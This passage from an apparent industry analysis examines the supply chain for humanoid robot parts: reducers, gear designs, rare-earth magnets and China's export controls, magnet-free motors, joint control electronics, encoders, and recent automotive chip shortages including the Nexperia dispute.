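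Reducer prices keep falling. Laifual's average price fell from about 795 yuan in 2023 to 571 in 2025, partly because the company was cutting prices to gain market share. Its production cost also fell, from 482 yuan per reducer in the first half of 2025 to 351 a year later, helped by a shift to smaller sizes. Cheaper reducers raise a robot maker's closure ratio by cost even if it makes no more of its own parts. At 571 yuan (about $86) each, the 22 reducers that the hypothetical humanoid plant buys would cost $1,900 instead of $5,300, and its closure by cost would rise from 74% to 82%.

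Roller screws are at an earlier stage. *The Rise of Chinese Humanoid Robots*, by the Chinese screw maker KGG, says that Switzerland's GSA, Sweden's Ewellix and Japan's THK long dominated precision screws and charged over 5,000 yuan each. At that price, the 14 screws in Bank of America Institute's robot would cost about $10,500, nearly a third of its parts budget. KGG says Chinese firms are changing this, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. It started work on its own roller screws five years ago, which is consistent with the time Gasgoo gives for newcomers to reducers.

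### Joints with fewer precision parts

Pressing gears into shape avoids slow machining, with key steps taking seconds instead of minutes. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, plans to start mass-producing pressed strain wave gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). Schaeffler says the method cuts manufacturing costs by more than 25% and material use by more than 75%. It has supplied over 2 million pressed strain wave gearboxes in the past ten years, so the process is proven. The company claims torque and efficiency comparable to those of machined gears. Whether pressed gears also match machined ones in backlash and service life will matter just as much in a robot's wrist.

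Pressing moves most of the precision work from the gear to the die. The die still has to be accurate to within micrometres, but it can shape a great many gears. A robot industry trying to make its own parts would therefore need fewer precision machines for each robot.

Designers can also use less gearing, or none. Without friction, a motor driving a joint that needs 100 newton-metres of torque must supply 1 with a 100:1 reducer, 10 with a 10:1 reducer, and 100 with no reducer. In a given motor, ten times the torque takes ten times the current and produces a hundred times the heat in the coils, so the designer needs a bigger motor with more copper and magnet. But less gearing also reduces the resistance that the motor's inertia adds to the limb. This resistance rises with the square of the gear ratio, so going from 100:1 to 10:1 with the same motor cuts it a hundredfold. The limb then gives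 way more easily when it hits something, and the gears are less likely to break.

Joints without gears already exist in large numbers. KrASIA's *31-year-old founder steers Direct Drive Tech toward Hong Kong IPO* reports that the Chinese company has shipped more than five million reducer-free drive units for consumer robots. Few consumer robots need nearly as much torque as a humanoid's knee, so the figure is stronger evidence for gearless wheels and light joints than for gearless legs.

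Moulded plastic gears are cheap and need no grinding, but they wear faster than metal ones, soften when hot and slowly deform under load, which limits them to fingers and other lightly loaded joints. Printed metal gears are too rough for a precise joint and still need grinding. A motor elsewhere in the body can pull a limb through cables with almost no backlash. However, cables stretch and fray, and the work of tightening and replacing them offsets some of the work saved in making gears.

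All of these designs still have shafts or pulleys that turn, so they need bearings. A robot industry could give up strain wave gears by accepting heavier or less precise robots, but giving up bearings would be much harder.

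## Motors, rare-earth magnets and the alternatives

Engineers built electric motors for about 150 years before neodymium magnets went on sale in the 1980s, so a robot industry could manage without rare earths if it accepted heavier joints. The extra weight matters much more in some machines than in others.

### What a stronger magnet changes

In a permanent-magnet motor, current in the coils pushes on the magnetic field at the rotor's surface. The force on each square metre of that surface is B × A, where B is the strength of the field and A is the current per metre of circumference. Multiplying this by the rotor's surface area and its radius gives the torque:

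T = 2 × V × B × A,

where V is the rotor's volume. A rotor 60 millimetres across and 30 long, with a field of 0.8 tesla and 25,000 amperes per metre, would ideally produce about 3.4 newton-metres.

A designer can get more torque from the same volume by raising the current or the magnetic field. Heat limits the current, because the heat in the coils rises with the square of the current, even when the joint is not moving. A humanoid standing still with bent knees does no mechanical work, but its knee motors need current the whole time. A stronger magnet adds torque without adding heat. With a magnet a third as strong, the same motor would need three times the current for the same torque and produce nine times the heat.

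Engineers compare magnets by their energy product, the highest value that a magnet can reach when its flux density is multiplied by the opposing field it works against. The figure determines how much magnet a motor needs. Ignoring leakage, the smallest volume of magnet that can maintain a field B in a gap is

magnet volume = B² × gap volume / (μ₀ × energy product),

where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. The usual unit is the megagauss-oersted (MGOe), about 8 kilojoules per cubic metre. The figures below come from the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency.

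| Magnet | Energy product, MGOe |
|---|---|
| Neodymium-iron-boron with little or no heavy rare earth | 30–45 |
| Iron nitride | 35–40, in theory |
| Aluminium-nickel-cobalt | 5–9 |
| Ferrite, a ceramic based on iron oxide | 3–5 |

Maintaining 0.8 tesla in a gap of one cubic centimetre takes at least 1.6 cubic centimetres of a 40 MGOe neodymium magnet, which weighs 12 grams. A 4 MGOe ferrite would take 16 cubic centimetres and weigh nearly 80 grams.

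As neodymium magnets heat up, they lose coercivity, the ability to withstand an opposing magnetic field without losing their magnetisation. A motor's coils produce such a field when the motor works hard, so magnet makers add dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. These raise coercivity but slightly weaken the magnet. Magnets for electric car motors contain 8.5 to 11% heavy rare earths by weight, according to the IEA, and those for industrial motors usually contain somewhat less.

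### How much magnet a humanoid holds

Adamas Intelligence expects an advanced humanoid to contain about 4 kilograms of neodymium magnet, depending on its number of joints (*Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*). Argus Media gives industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kilograms. These figures are consistent with CRU's 1 to 2 kilograms of rare earths per robot, because only about 30% of the magnet's weight is rare earth and most of the rest is iron. But 4 kilograms is twice what the hypothetical humanoid plant was assumed to buy per robot, and would lower the plant's closure by mass from 82% to about 78%.

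The supply of neodymium magnets looks ample at today's scale. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 times the world's yearly output. If that calculation assumed 4 kilograms of magnets per robot, the world makes about 215,000 tons a year, enough for 54 million humanoids. The supply of reducers would run out at 500,000. Adamas calls magnets arguably the greatest hurdle for the robotics industry. That may be right for billions of robots, but it is hard to defend for the first few million, at least in terms of quantity.

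### From ore to magnet

Rare earths occur together in ore and are chemically very similar. Hard-rock ore must be crushed, milled and concentrated before chemical plants can dissolve out the rare earths. A salt solution can extract them without crushing from some clays in southern China and Myanmar, and these clays supply much of the world's dysprosium and terbium.

Separating the rare earths from one another is the hardest part of the chemistry. A plant mixes the dissolved rare earths with an oily liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbours, lets the two liquids settle apart, and repeats the process through dozens or hundreds of stages. A smelter then turns the resulting oxides into metal, using electric current in a bath of molten salt for the light rare earths and usually a reaction with calcium in a vacuum furnace for the heavy ones.

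To make the alloy, a strip caster pours molten neodymium, iron and boron onto a cold, turning wheel, where the metal freezes into flakes. Jets of gas smash the flakes into a powder with grains a few micrometres across. Each grain magnetises most strongly in one direction, so a press compacts the powder inside a magnetic field that lines the grains up. A furnace then sinters the block, fusing the grains without melting them completely. Saws and grinders cut the brittle block to shape, a coating keeps it from rusting, and a pulse of current through a coil magnetises it.

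Manufacturers can add dysprosium to the alloy from the start, but it is most effective at the edges of the grains, where demagnetisation begins. In grain boundary diffusion, they coat the finished magnet with a heavy rare earth and heat it so that the metal seeps in along those edges. This gives the same resistance to demagnetisation with much less dysprosium.

Shares of output are easier to find than hours of labour, so the middle column of the table is partly a judgement.

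| Step | Automation | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Some remotely operated equipment, as at Bayan Obo in China | 60% of magnet rare earths (2024) |
| Separation | Continuous flow under automatic control | 91% of refined output (2024) |
| Metal, alloy and powder | Furnaces, casters and mills do the work | Few equipment makers elsewhere |
| Pressing, sintering and cutting | Machines do the work, but settings depend on experience | 94% of sintered magnets (2024) |
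| Motor winding | Highly automated in large runs | No comparable figure |

China mined about 69% of the world's rare earths in 2025, according to Andaman Partners' *Rare Earths Remain a China-Controlled Supply Chain Despite Diversification Efforts* (2026). This figure covers all rare earths, not just the four used in these magnets.

The machinery is another source of dependence. The IEA reports that equipment for making metal, alloy and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much outside China and often takes two to three times as long to arrive. Only one supplier outside China sells equipment for grain boundary diffusion. Know-how is also scarce outside China, where factories can buy saws that are accurate enough but lack the practice to cut magnet blocks quickly and in quantity. Much of what people know about sintering comes from trial and error. A robot workforce could run the furnaces fairly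 soon, but someone would first have to repeat those trials or obtain the records.

### Winding the motor

Making the motors is less of an obstacle. A press stamps toothed rings from thin sheets of electrical steel, and a machine stacks and bonds them into the stator, the part that holds the coils. Thin sheets with insulation between them keep stray currents from wasting energy in the steel. Another machine lines the slots with insulation and winds copper wire around the teeth. Many makers build the stator from separate teeth because a winder can pack wire more tightly onto a single tooth than through the narrow slots of a complete ring.

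The coil ends then have to be soldered or welded together, and resin fills the gaps so that the wires cannot rub and heat can escape. On the rotor, a fixture holds each magnet in place while the glue sets. Many factories magnetise the rotor only after this step, because magnetised parts pull hard on steel tools and each other.

Fanuc's motor plants already do most of this with robots. Small runs still need more manual work, especially on the loose coil ends, which bend unpredictably. These runs are common while humanoid designs keep changing.

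### The export controls of 2025 and 2026

On 4 April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Neodymium was never on that list, as Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, told S&P Global (2026). But China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or stopped their lines.

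On an earnings call on 22 April 2025, Elon Musk said that the licensing rules had also delayed magnets for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted an assurance that they would not be used for military purposes. He added that Tesla didn't need permanent magnets everywhere, but had chosen them for the robot's arms because the motors there had to be as small as possible.

China granted licences over the following months and exports recovered. The total for 2025 was 57,000 tons, according to the IEA, against 58,000 tons in 2024. The yearly totals show almost no sign of the disruption, even though factories ran out of parts within weeks and had to stop.

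In October 2025, China extended its export controls to much of the equipment for processing rare earths and to five more elements, including holmium, which magnet makers had begun to use in place of dysprosium. The new rules also covered foreign products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths. A 60-kilogram humanoid with 4 kilograms of Chinese magnets would be about 2% rare earth, so a foreign robot maker would probably have needed a Chinese licence to sell it.

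A month later, China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026, as China Daily's *China suspends some rare earths, lithium battery export control measures* (2025) reported. The April licensing requirements stayed in force. On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Exporters still needed licences for dysprosium and terbium at the start of December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

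Dysprosium and terbium also still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to IEA figures cited by BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. For a robot maker, the delay matters more than the price. At the $100 a kilogram assumed for the hypothetical plant, the magnets in each robot cost $400. Even if the whole magnet, and not just these two elements, became five times as expensive, the extra $1,600 would add less than 5% to a $35,000 parts bill.

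The episode is good evidence that a robot maker outside China can lose access to magnets at short notice, however few it needs. The roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would have held about 64 tons of magnets, around a thousandth of China's exports. The episode is weaker evidence of how dependent a large robot industry would be. Robot makers in China needed no export licence, so the controls did not test a production loop inside the country. The acute shortage also eased within months, too soon for anyone to design new motors or build new magnet plants.

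After Chinese restrictions in 2010 raised some rare-earth prices as much as tenfold, the Japanese government and industry redesigned motors and other products, and Japan's demand for rare earths is still nearly 30% lower than in 2010. This suggests that firms can cut their use substantially, but Japan's reduction took years and happened in a market that was not doubling.

New supply will also take years. The IEA expects existing magnet plants outside China, with their planned expansions, to meet well under 20% of demand outside China in 2035. It estimates that meeting all of that demand would take about $60 billion of investment over a decade, from mines to magnets. That is modest by the AI industry's standards, so equipment, permits and skills will probably limit expansion more than money will.

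### Other magnets: ferrite and iron nitride

Ferrite is cheap, contains no rare earths and is already used in millions of loudspeakers and small motors. But its field is only about a third as strong as that of neodymium magnets. Designers can compensate by standing the magnets on edge, like the spokes of a wheel, so that two large magnet faces feed their field into one narrower piece of steel. Ferrite has a tenth of the energy product of neodymium magnets and two-thirds of the density, so replacing a humanoid's 4 kilograms of neodymium magnets without weakening the field would take about 26 kilograms, which no designer would put in a 60-kilogram robot. A ferrite robot would instead have weaker fields and larger coils, and would still be much heavier than one with neodymium magnets.

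Sources differ on how well ferrite magnets perform at high temperatures. The IEA lists poor high-temperature performance as a drawback, while Signal Integrity Journal's *Magnetic materials that could replace rare earths in EV motors* says that ferrite allows a motor to run hotter. Both are partly right, because a ferrite magnet's field weakens as it heats up, but the magnet also becomes harder to demagnetise.

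Iron nitride is the more ambitious option. Its very high magnetisation means it could in theory nearly match neodymium magnets, but it is hard to make into a solid block. According to *Effects of alloying and strain on the magnetic properties of Fe16N2* (2013), the compound breaks down near 500 kelvin, or about 230°C. A motor can stay below that temperature, but the usual way of fusing magnet powder, sintering, requires around 1,000°C. *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025) notes that the properties of the bulk material remain largely unexplored because a pure block is so hard to produce. Pressed laboratory samples have reached an energy product of about 3.5 MGOe, no better than ferrite.

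Iron nitride's other problem is low coercivity. When a walking robot stumbles, its leg motors draw a burst of current to catch it, and the coils' field could permanently weaken the magnets. E-Mobility Engineering's *Freedom from rare earth magnets?* reports that, partly for this reason, iron nitride is not a drop-in replacement and motors must be redesigned around it. In the same article, the developer says that a car motor redesigned this way could be 10% smaller and lighter than one with neodymium magnets, but the figure comes from a simulation.

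That developer, the American company Niron Magnetics, binds its first magnets with plastic and plans a denser second generation. It once told Adamas Intelligence that it aimed to have the second generation in 2023, with a field strong enough for electric cars. In January 2026 it showed prototype motors meant for vehicles and robot actuators, according to S&P Global's *CES 2026* (2026), and in June it presented loudspeakers with its magnets. Its 1,500-ton plant in Minnesota was still a steel frame in September (Niron Magnetics, 2026). In November, the company announced a $1.8 billion plant in Alabama with 700 jobs. Investors evidently take the material seriously, but no published test has yet shown a robot joint performing as well with iron nitride as with neodymium.

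### Motors without magnets

Four established kinds of motor have no permanent magnets at all.

In a **synchronous reluctance** motor, the rotor is a stack of steel sheets with curved slots. Magnetic field lines pass easily along the steel but not across the slots, so the rotor turns to line up with the rotating field of the coils. Manufacturers sell these motors for pumps and fans. The coils create the whole field, which takes extra current, so some designers put a little ferrite in the slots to reduce that current.

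A **switched reluctance** motor has a plain toothed rotor, and electronics switch the coils on in turn to pull the nearest tooth along. The rotor is cheap and very robust. Researchers in Japan have built one the size of a Toyota Prius motor with comparable torque, so a magnet-free motor need not always be larger. But the torque comes in pulses, which cause noise and vibration. Smooth control can reduce the pulses, but they are a problem in a joint that has to hold a part steady. These motors are already used in vacuum cleaners and heavy loaders.

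An **induction** motor has aluminium or copper bars in its rotor. The moving magnetic field of the stator coils induces currents in the bars, which make the rotor magnetic. This is the most common industrial motor, and Tesla's first cars used it. To hold a limb still, it needs current in both the coils and the bars. Both heat up, and heat is harder to remove from the rotor than from the stator around it.

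A **wound rotor** motor replaces the magnets with coils, which get direct current through sliding contacts or a rotating transformer. BMW and Renault sell electric cars with such motors. The contacts wear, and they take up too much space for a robot's wrist.

Success in cars doesn't carry over to robot joints, because coils produce weaker fields relative to magnets as motors get smaller. If a designer halves every dimension of a motor, the copper in each coil has a quarter of the cross-section and carries a quarter of the current at the same current density. The gap the field has to cross is also halved, so the field falls by half. A magnet scaled down the same way produces the same field as before. Small coils shed heat better and can carry somewhat more current for their size, but this makes up only part of the loss. All four motors depend on coils for their field, so they compare best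 with magnet motors at the size of a car's drive motor and worst at the size of a finger.

Adamas Intelligence points out that they also need more copper. Using them would ease the magnet supply problem but add to the copper supply problem, though copper comes from far more countries than magnets do.

### Where the extra weight goes

The cost of a heavier motor depends on which joints have to lift it. Take an arm stretched out horizontally, with a hand and load of 3 kilograms at 60 centimetres from the shoulder. The wrist actuator weighs 0.8 kilograms and sits at 50 centimetres, and the elbow actuator weighs 1.2 kilograms and sits at 25. Ignoring the weight of the frame, the shoulder must supply

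9.81 × (3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.25) = 24.5 newton-metres.

Suppose magnet-free actuators weigh 50% more for the same torque, and an actuator's weight is proportional to its torque. The wrist actuator goes from 0.8 to 1.2 kilograms. The elbow has to lift it, so the elbow's torque rises by 8% and its actuator goes from 1.2 kilograms to 1.94, rather than the 1.8 it would weigh if its torque had not changed. The shoulder has to lift both, so its torque rises by 15%, to 28.3 newton-metres. If the shoulder actuator weighed 2 kilograms before, it now weighs 3.5. The three together go from 4 kilograms to 6.6, an increase of 65% rather than 50%.

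In a humanoid, the hips, knees and ankles have to carry the extra 5 kilograms from two arms, and their own actuators are heavier too. The robot needs a bigger battery to move this weight, and the battery adds more. Rare-earth motors also use about 20 to 40% less energy than ordinary motors, according to the IEA. If motors took all of a robot's power, a robot that runs for two hours on a charge with rare-earth motors would run for only 1.2 to 1.6 hours with ordinary ones.

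A factory arm bolted to the floor avoids much of this because the motor that turns its base stays in place, the floor carries the weight, and the mains supplies the power. Its lower joints could probably use magnet-free motors with little loss, while the wrist kept its magnets. The same goes for the conveyors, pumps and many of the machine tools in a robot factory. An industry short of magnets could therefore save them for walking robots and for the arms and hands of wheeled ones.

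### Fewer heavy rare earths, and recycling

The quickest way around the April 2025 licensing is to keep neodymium and leave out dysprosium and terbium. Finer grains raise a magnet's coercivity, and better cooling reduces how much coercivity the motor needs. The IEA places magnets with little or no heavy rare earth between pilot and commercial scale, and lists robotics among their uses. These magnets keep most of the performance of ordinary neodymium magnets, so robot makers would not have to redesign the whole machine. But they still depend on Chinese refining and magnet plants, and the suspended October rules could cover them if China put those rules into effect.

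Recycling is of limited help, since about three-quarters of today's recycled supply is scrap from magnet factories, most of them in China. Old magnets are hard to recover because they are usually small and buried in mixed waste. Robots could be easier to recycle because their maker knows where each magnet is and what it contains, and worn-out robot hands would supply magnets for new ones.

The main limit on magnet recycling is growth in robot production. If output doubled every year and each robot lasted three years, the number of robots retired in any year would be an eighth of the number built. Recovering 90% of the magnets in the retired robots would cover about 11% of what the new ones need, and mines and magnet plants would have to supply the rest.

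## Chips, encoders and power electronics

Each joint needs its own small computer, sensors and power switches to control its motor. Most of these parts are cheap, and chip makers produce nearly all of them with decades-old processes. Two recent shortages in the car industry show how quickly a factory can stop without them.

### The circuit board of one joint

Texas Instruments' *48V 1kW Robot Joint Motor Control With Industrial Communication Reference Design* (2025) describes the electronics of a humanoid joint with a 1-kilowatt motor. The electronics fit on a disc 70 millimetres across with a hole through the middle. The main chip is a microcontroller, a small computer with its processor and interfaces on one piece of silicon. One of its two cores controls the motor and the other handles communication (Texas Instruments, 2025).

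The motor has three groups of coils, called phases. Current to each phase passes through a 0.001-ohm resistor, so 50 amperes produce 50 millivolts, which a sensor chip measures. An encoder measures the rotor's angle. The microcontroller uses the currents and the angle to calculate the voltage each phase needs for the coils to pull on the magnets in the most effective direction.

It sets these voltages with six switches, two per phase. The upper switch connects the phase to the 48-volt supply, and the lower one connects it to ground. If the upper switch is on 75% of the time and the lower one 25%, the phase gets 36 volts on average. The microcontroller's output is too weak to work a large switch quickly, so a gate driver supplies the burst of current needed. The two switches in a phase must never be on together, because that would short-circuit the supply.

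This cycle usually repeats 8,000 to 32,000 times a second, according to Electronic Design's *GaN Powers High-Efficiency Motor Joints in Humanoid Robots*. Slower loops around it control the joint's speed and position, and the robot's main computer coordinates all the joints over a shared network.

| Part | Per joint | In 28 joints |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 1 | 28 |
| Power switches | 6 | 168 |
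| Gate drivers, each serving two switches | 3 | 84 |
| Current sensors | 3 | 84 |
| Encoders | 2 | 56 |
| Network chips | 2 | 56 |

Each gate driver shares a package with its two switches, so the board has about 16 chips, including voltage converters, memory and other supporting parts. A robot with 28 such joints would have about 450 chips, not counting those in its hands. Electronic Design puts the number of motors at about 40 in the body and more than 10 in each hand, which would require at least 360 switches at six per motor. Mouser's *Infineon Technologies GaN-Based Motor Control for Humanoid Robots* gives the chip maker Infineon's figure of up to 600 switches for a robot with more than 70 joints. At six per joint, 70 joints would need only 420, so Infineon is probably also counting switches in the battery and power supplies, or joints that use several switches in parallel.

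Small joints can work with fewer current sensors. A 32-millimetre board from the chip maker EPC measures the current in only two of the motor's three phases, because the three currents add up to zero and the microcontroller can calculate the third.

### Why old processes are good enough

Nearly all of these are mature-node chips, made with processes of 28 nanometres and above. The main exception is the robot's central computer, which runs the vision and planning software. It needs a fast processor and a lot of memory, both made in the newest chip plants. But a robot needs only one or two such processors, compared with hundreds of simple chips.

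Smaller transistors make a processor faster and more energy-efficient, but they do little for a power switch, which has to withstand a high voltage when it is off. Silicon breaks down at about 30 volts per micrometre, so a switch rated at 100 volts needs at least 3 micrometres of silicon to block the current, more than a hundred times 28 nanometres. The switch also needs a large area to carry tens of amperes without overheating.

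Sensor chips also gain little from newer processes, because random differences between transistors that should be identical cause measurement errors, and these differences grow as the transistors shrink. The microcontroller would benefit most from a newer process, but it is already fast enough to control a motor, and the memory that keeps its program when the power is off is hard to build below 28 nanometres. Newer processes also need much more expensive masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of a chip. Humanoid makers have only thousands of robots over which to spread that cost, compared with a hundred million phones for a maker of smartphone processors.

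### Measuring an angle to a second of arc

Most encoders are magnetic or optical. In a common magnetic type, a small magnet on the end of the shaft faces a chip containing Hall sensors, which produce a voltage proportional to the magnetic field through them. Sensors placed at right angles give the sine and cosine of the shaft's angle, and the chip calculates the angle from the two.

The encoder on EPC's board gives 1,024 pulses per turn, or one every 0.35 degrees. That is coarse, but if the encoder sits on the motor side of a 100:1 reducer, each pulse corresponds to only 0.0035 degrees at the limb. An encoder there cannot detect flex in the reducer or play in its teeth, so the Texas Instruments board reads a second encoder at the reducer's output. This one has to be much finer because no gear divides its errors.

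An optical encoder shines light through or off a disc with a ring of fine lines. As the disc turns, the light reaching a detector rises and falls. A second detector, a quarter of a line spacing away, shows the direction of movement, and the two signals together show how far the disc has moved between one line and the next. Another track carries a unique code for each position, so the encoder gives the correct angle as soon as the power comes on.

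A 20-bit encoder divides a full turn into 2²⁰ steps:

360 × 3,600 / 1,048,576 = 1.24 seconds of arc,

where a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree. At the end of a 70-centimetre arm, one step is about 4 micrometres. The disc doesn't need a million lines. It might have 2,048, with the electronics dividing each interval into 512. On a track 40 millimetres across, the lines would be 61 micrometres apart and each step would be 0.12 micrometres.

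Fine steps don't guarantee accuracy. If the centre of that disc is 5 micrometres away from the axis of the shaft, the reading is wrong by up to

0.005 / 20 = 0.00025 radians, or 52 seconds of arc,

which is 42 steps. Alignment is therefore harder than printing the disc, which takes the same kind of photographic process as an early microchip. Two reading heads on opposite sides of the disc remove most of the error, because one reads too high when the other reads too low. Makers also calibrate encoders by turning them against a reference, recording the error at many angles and storing the corrections in the chip. Magnetic encoders need calibration too, since an off-centre magnet or the field of the motor distorts the reading, but they tolerate oil and dust better than optical ones.

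Engineers can calibrate an encoder without a more accurate one as a reference. Because a full turn is always exactly 360 degrees, they can compare two imperfect encoders in several relative positions and calculate the errors of both. A robot industry could therefore make and calibrate its own encoder discs fairly early, although it would still need the sensor chips.

### Silicon, silicon carbide and gallium nitride

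For decades, switches for motors have been made of silicon. In a robot that runs on 48 volts, the usual type is the MOSFET, a transistor switched on and off by the voltage on its gate. Factory arms that run on mains power often use the IGBT, which handles high voltages well. But it wastes more energy each time it switches, and Electronics For You's *GaN Inverter Reference Design for Robotics* notes that the heat sinks can take up more than 30% of the inverter, the circuit that contains the switches.

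Silicon carbide and gallium nitride can both withstand an electric field roughly ten times as strong as silicon can. The layer that blocks current when the switch is off can therefore be much thinner, so it has less resistance when the switch is on. Silicon carbide suits the high voltages of electric cars and large industrial drives. Gallium nitride is better at lower voltages and switches faster, which makes it attractive for small robot joints.

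The advantage comes partly from shorter dead time, the pause after one switch in a pair turns off and before the other turns on. Electronic Design gives about 1 microsecond for silicon and 10 to 20 nanoseconds for gallium nitride. At 100,000 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 10 microseconds and contains two pauses, which would take up 20% of the cycle with silicon and at most 0.4% with gallium nitride. Faster cycles also make the current smoother, and the board draws less charge from its capacitors in each cycle. Small ceramic capacitors can therefore replace bulky electrolytic ones, which saves considerable space on a ring-shaped board 5 to 10 centimetres across.

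Most of these figures come from Texas Instruments, which sells gallium nitride chips. The case for these chips is strongest inside a robot's wrist or elbow. A factory arm whose electronics sit in a cabinet would gain much less from them.

China refines nearly all of the world's gallium, but the new switches need so little that a shortage would be easier to manage than one of rare-earth magnets. Makers usually grow the gallium nitride as a layer a few micrometres thick on an ordinary silicon wafer. A switch with an area of 10 square millimetres and a 5-micrometre layer contains about a quarter of a milligram of gallium. At that size, a robot's 168 switches together contain less than a twentieth of a gram, compared with 4 kilograms of magnets. Even if the growth process wasted 95% of the gallium, suppliers could keep enough for a million robots in a small storeroom. If they ran out, designers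 could go back to silicon and accept larger boards.

### Inside an older chip plant

A chip plant, or fab, processes round silicon wafers that each hold hundreds or thousands of chips. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film and print a pattern on it through a mask. They then etch the exposed areas, deposit new material or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. They repeat these steps for each layer, so a wafer spends weeks or months in the plant.

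People do almost none of this work directly. How much they carry depends largely on wafer size. In plants for 12-inch wafers, vehicles on overhead rails usually carry sealed boxes of 25 wafers between machines. In many 8-inch plants, which are older, operators still push the boxes around on trolleys and load the machines. A mobile robot could easily carry the boxes. The technicians' tasks are harder for a robot. They open the machines, clean deposits off the chamber walls, replace worn parts, and run test wafers until the results are back within limits.

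Many machines in 8-inch plants date from the 1990s. Plants buy used ones for spares because some original parts are no longer made. Established equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Canon still support this market, and Chinese firms such as Naura have entered it. For a robot workforce, the machines' age is partly an advantage, since they are simpler than the newest ones and their faults are well known. However, much of what people know about keeping them running is not written down.

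Packaging comes next. A saw cuts the wafer into chips, and a machine glues each one to a metal frame, connects it with fine wires or clips, and seals it in plastic. Test machines then check every part. Workers feed these machines, clear jams and move trays. They handle far more separate items than workers in a fab, so companies have long sent wafers to lower-wage countries for these steps. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, has fabs in Hamburg and Manchester but packages its chips in China, Malaysia and the Philippines.

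### Two shortages of cheap chips

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, carmakers cut their chip orders because they expected to sell fewer cars. Makers of computers and other electronics took up the capacity, and when demand for cars recovered, chipmakers had none to spare. According to S&P Global, the shortage affected microcontrollers, analog chips and production capacity at many suppliers at once. Fortune (2022) reports that carmakers cancelled 11.3 million vehicles in 2021 for lack of chips and were expected to cancel another 3.8 million in 2022. In the autumn of 2022, Honda was still cutting output by 40% at one Japanese plant.

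This shortage shows how slowly production capacity responds. The second, which began in autumn 2025, centred on one company, Nexperia, which sells diodes, transistors and simple logic chips and is owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia after the United States warned that the company would otherwise go on a trade blacklist, according to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*. On 4 October China stopped Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting. Later that month the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the main packaging plant, in Dongguan, because the Chinese unit refused to pay for supplies, Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025) reported. Estimates of Dongguan's share of Nexperia's output range from about half to 70%.

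The missing parts typically cost less than a dollar each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Europe's carmakers warn of chip shortage as Nexperia halts China-bound wafer shipments*. They go into components such as airbag controllers, window switches and windscreen wipers. On 28 October Honda halted a car plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada (Tuoi Tre News' *Honda halts production at Mexico plant amid chip shortage* (2025)). More stoppages followed in Japan and China. Honda lowered its sales forecast from 3.62 million vehicles to 3.34 million because of the shortage, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Shortage Lingers as Honda Plans to Halt Output in Japan, China* (2025). Three of its Chinese plants stayed shut until 19 January 2026, although Arab News (2026) notes that Honda did not directly blame Nexperia for the closures.

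Nexperia's market share is a poor guide to the damage. S&P Global estimates that the company has about 5% of the world market for simple automotive silicon parts by revenue, but a much larger share by number of parts. Malay Mail (2025) repeats a German newspaper's figure that Nexperia supplies 49% of the electronic components in European cars. That is hard to reconcile with 5% unless it covers only cheap parts of the kind Nexperia sells. A car often has hundreds of these parts and can't leave the factory with one missing.

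By late October the French parts maker Valeo had already found alternatives for 95% of the volumes it bought from Nexperia, but its customers had not yet approved them. Carmakers have to test a new part in every control unit that uses it, and rival chip makers need time to raise output. An industry analyst told AFP that in the worst case the disruption could last 12 to 18 months.

Replacing the wafers took longer. Nexperia's Chinese unit began looking for other sources of transistor wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and adopted a 12-inch process from Chinese manufacturers around the end of March 2026. It reached trial production in July and August, the unit's head said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. This took about nine months, even though the chips are among the simplest on the market and the company already knew how to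 make them. The unit's head is a party to the dispute and has reason to present the recovery as fast. IGBT wafers were easier to replace, and by December 2025 the unit had secured enough local ones for its whole 2026 output, according to Reuters.

The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November 2025, and China had by then begun to grant export exemptions. But a Dutch court had separately restricted Wingtech's control of the company, and Nexperia pointed out that this ruling did not depend on the government's order. A year later the company was still split. The Dutch side was building packaging capacity because it had no access to the Chinese plants, which were cut off from European wafers, so the Chinese side was building its own wafer supply. Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan in May 2026, and in August a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries.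 In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech rejects the claims (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

Humanoid makers use the same kinds of parts, but so few that distributors' stocks could supply most of these makers for a while. They may also be able to approve a substitute faster than a carmaker can, though this advantage would shrink as robots come under stricter safety rules. Texas Instruments designed its joint board for safety certification, and a maker that changes a part in a certified circuit may have to repeat some of the tests.

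### Capacity and trade barriers in late 2026

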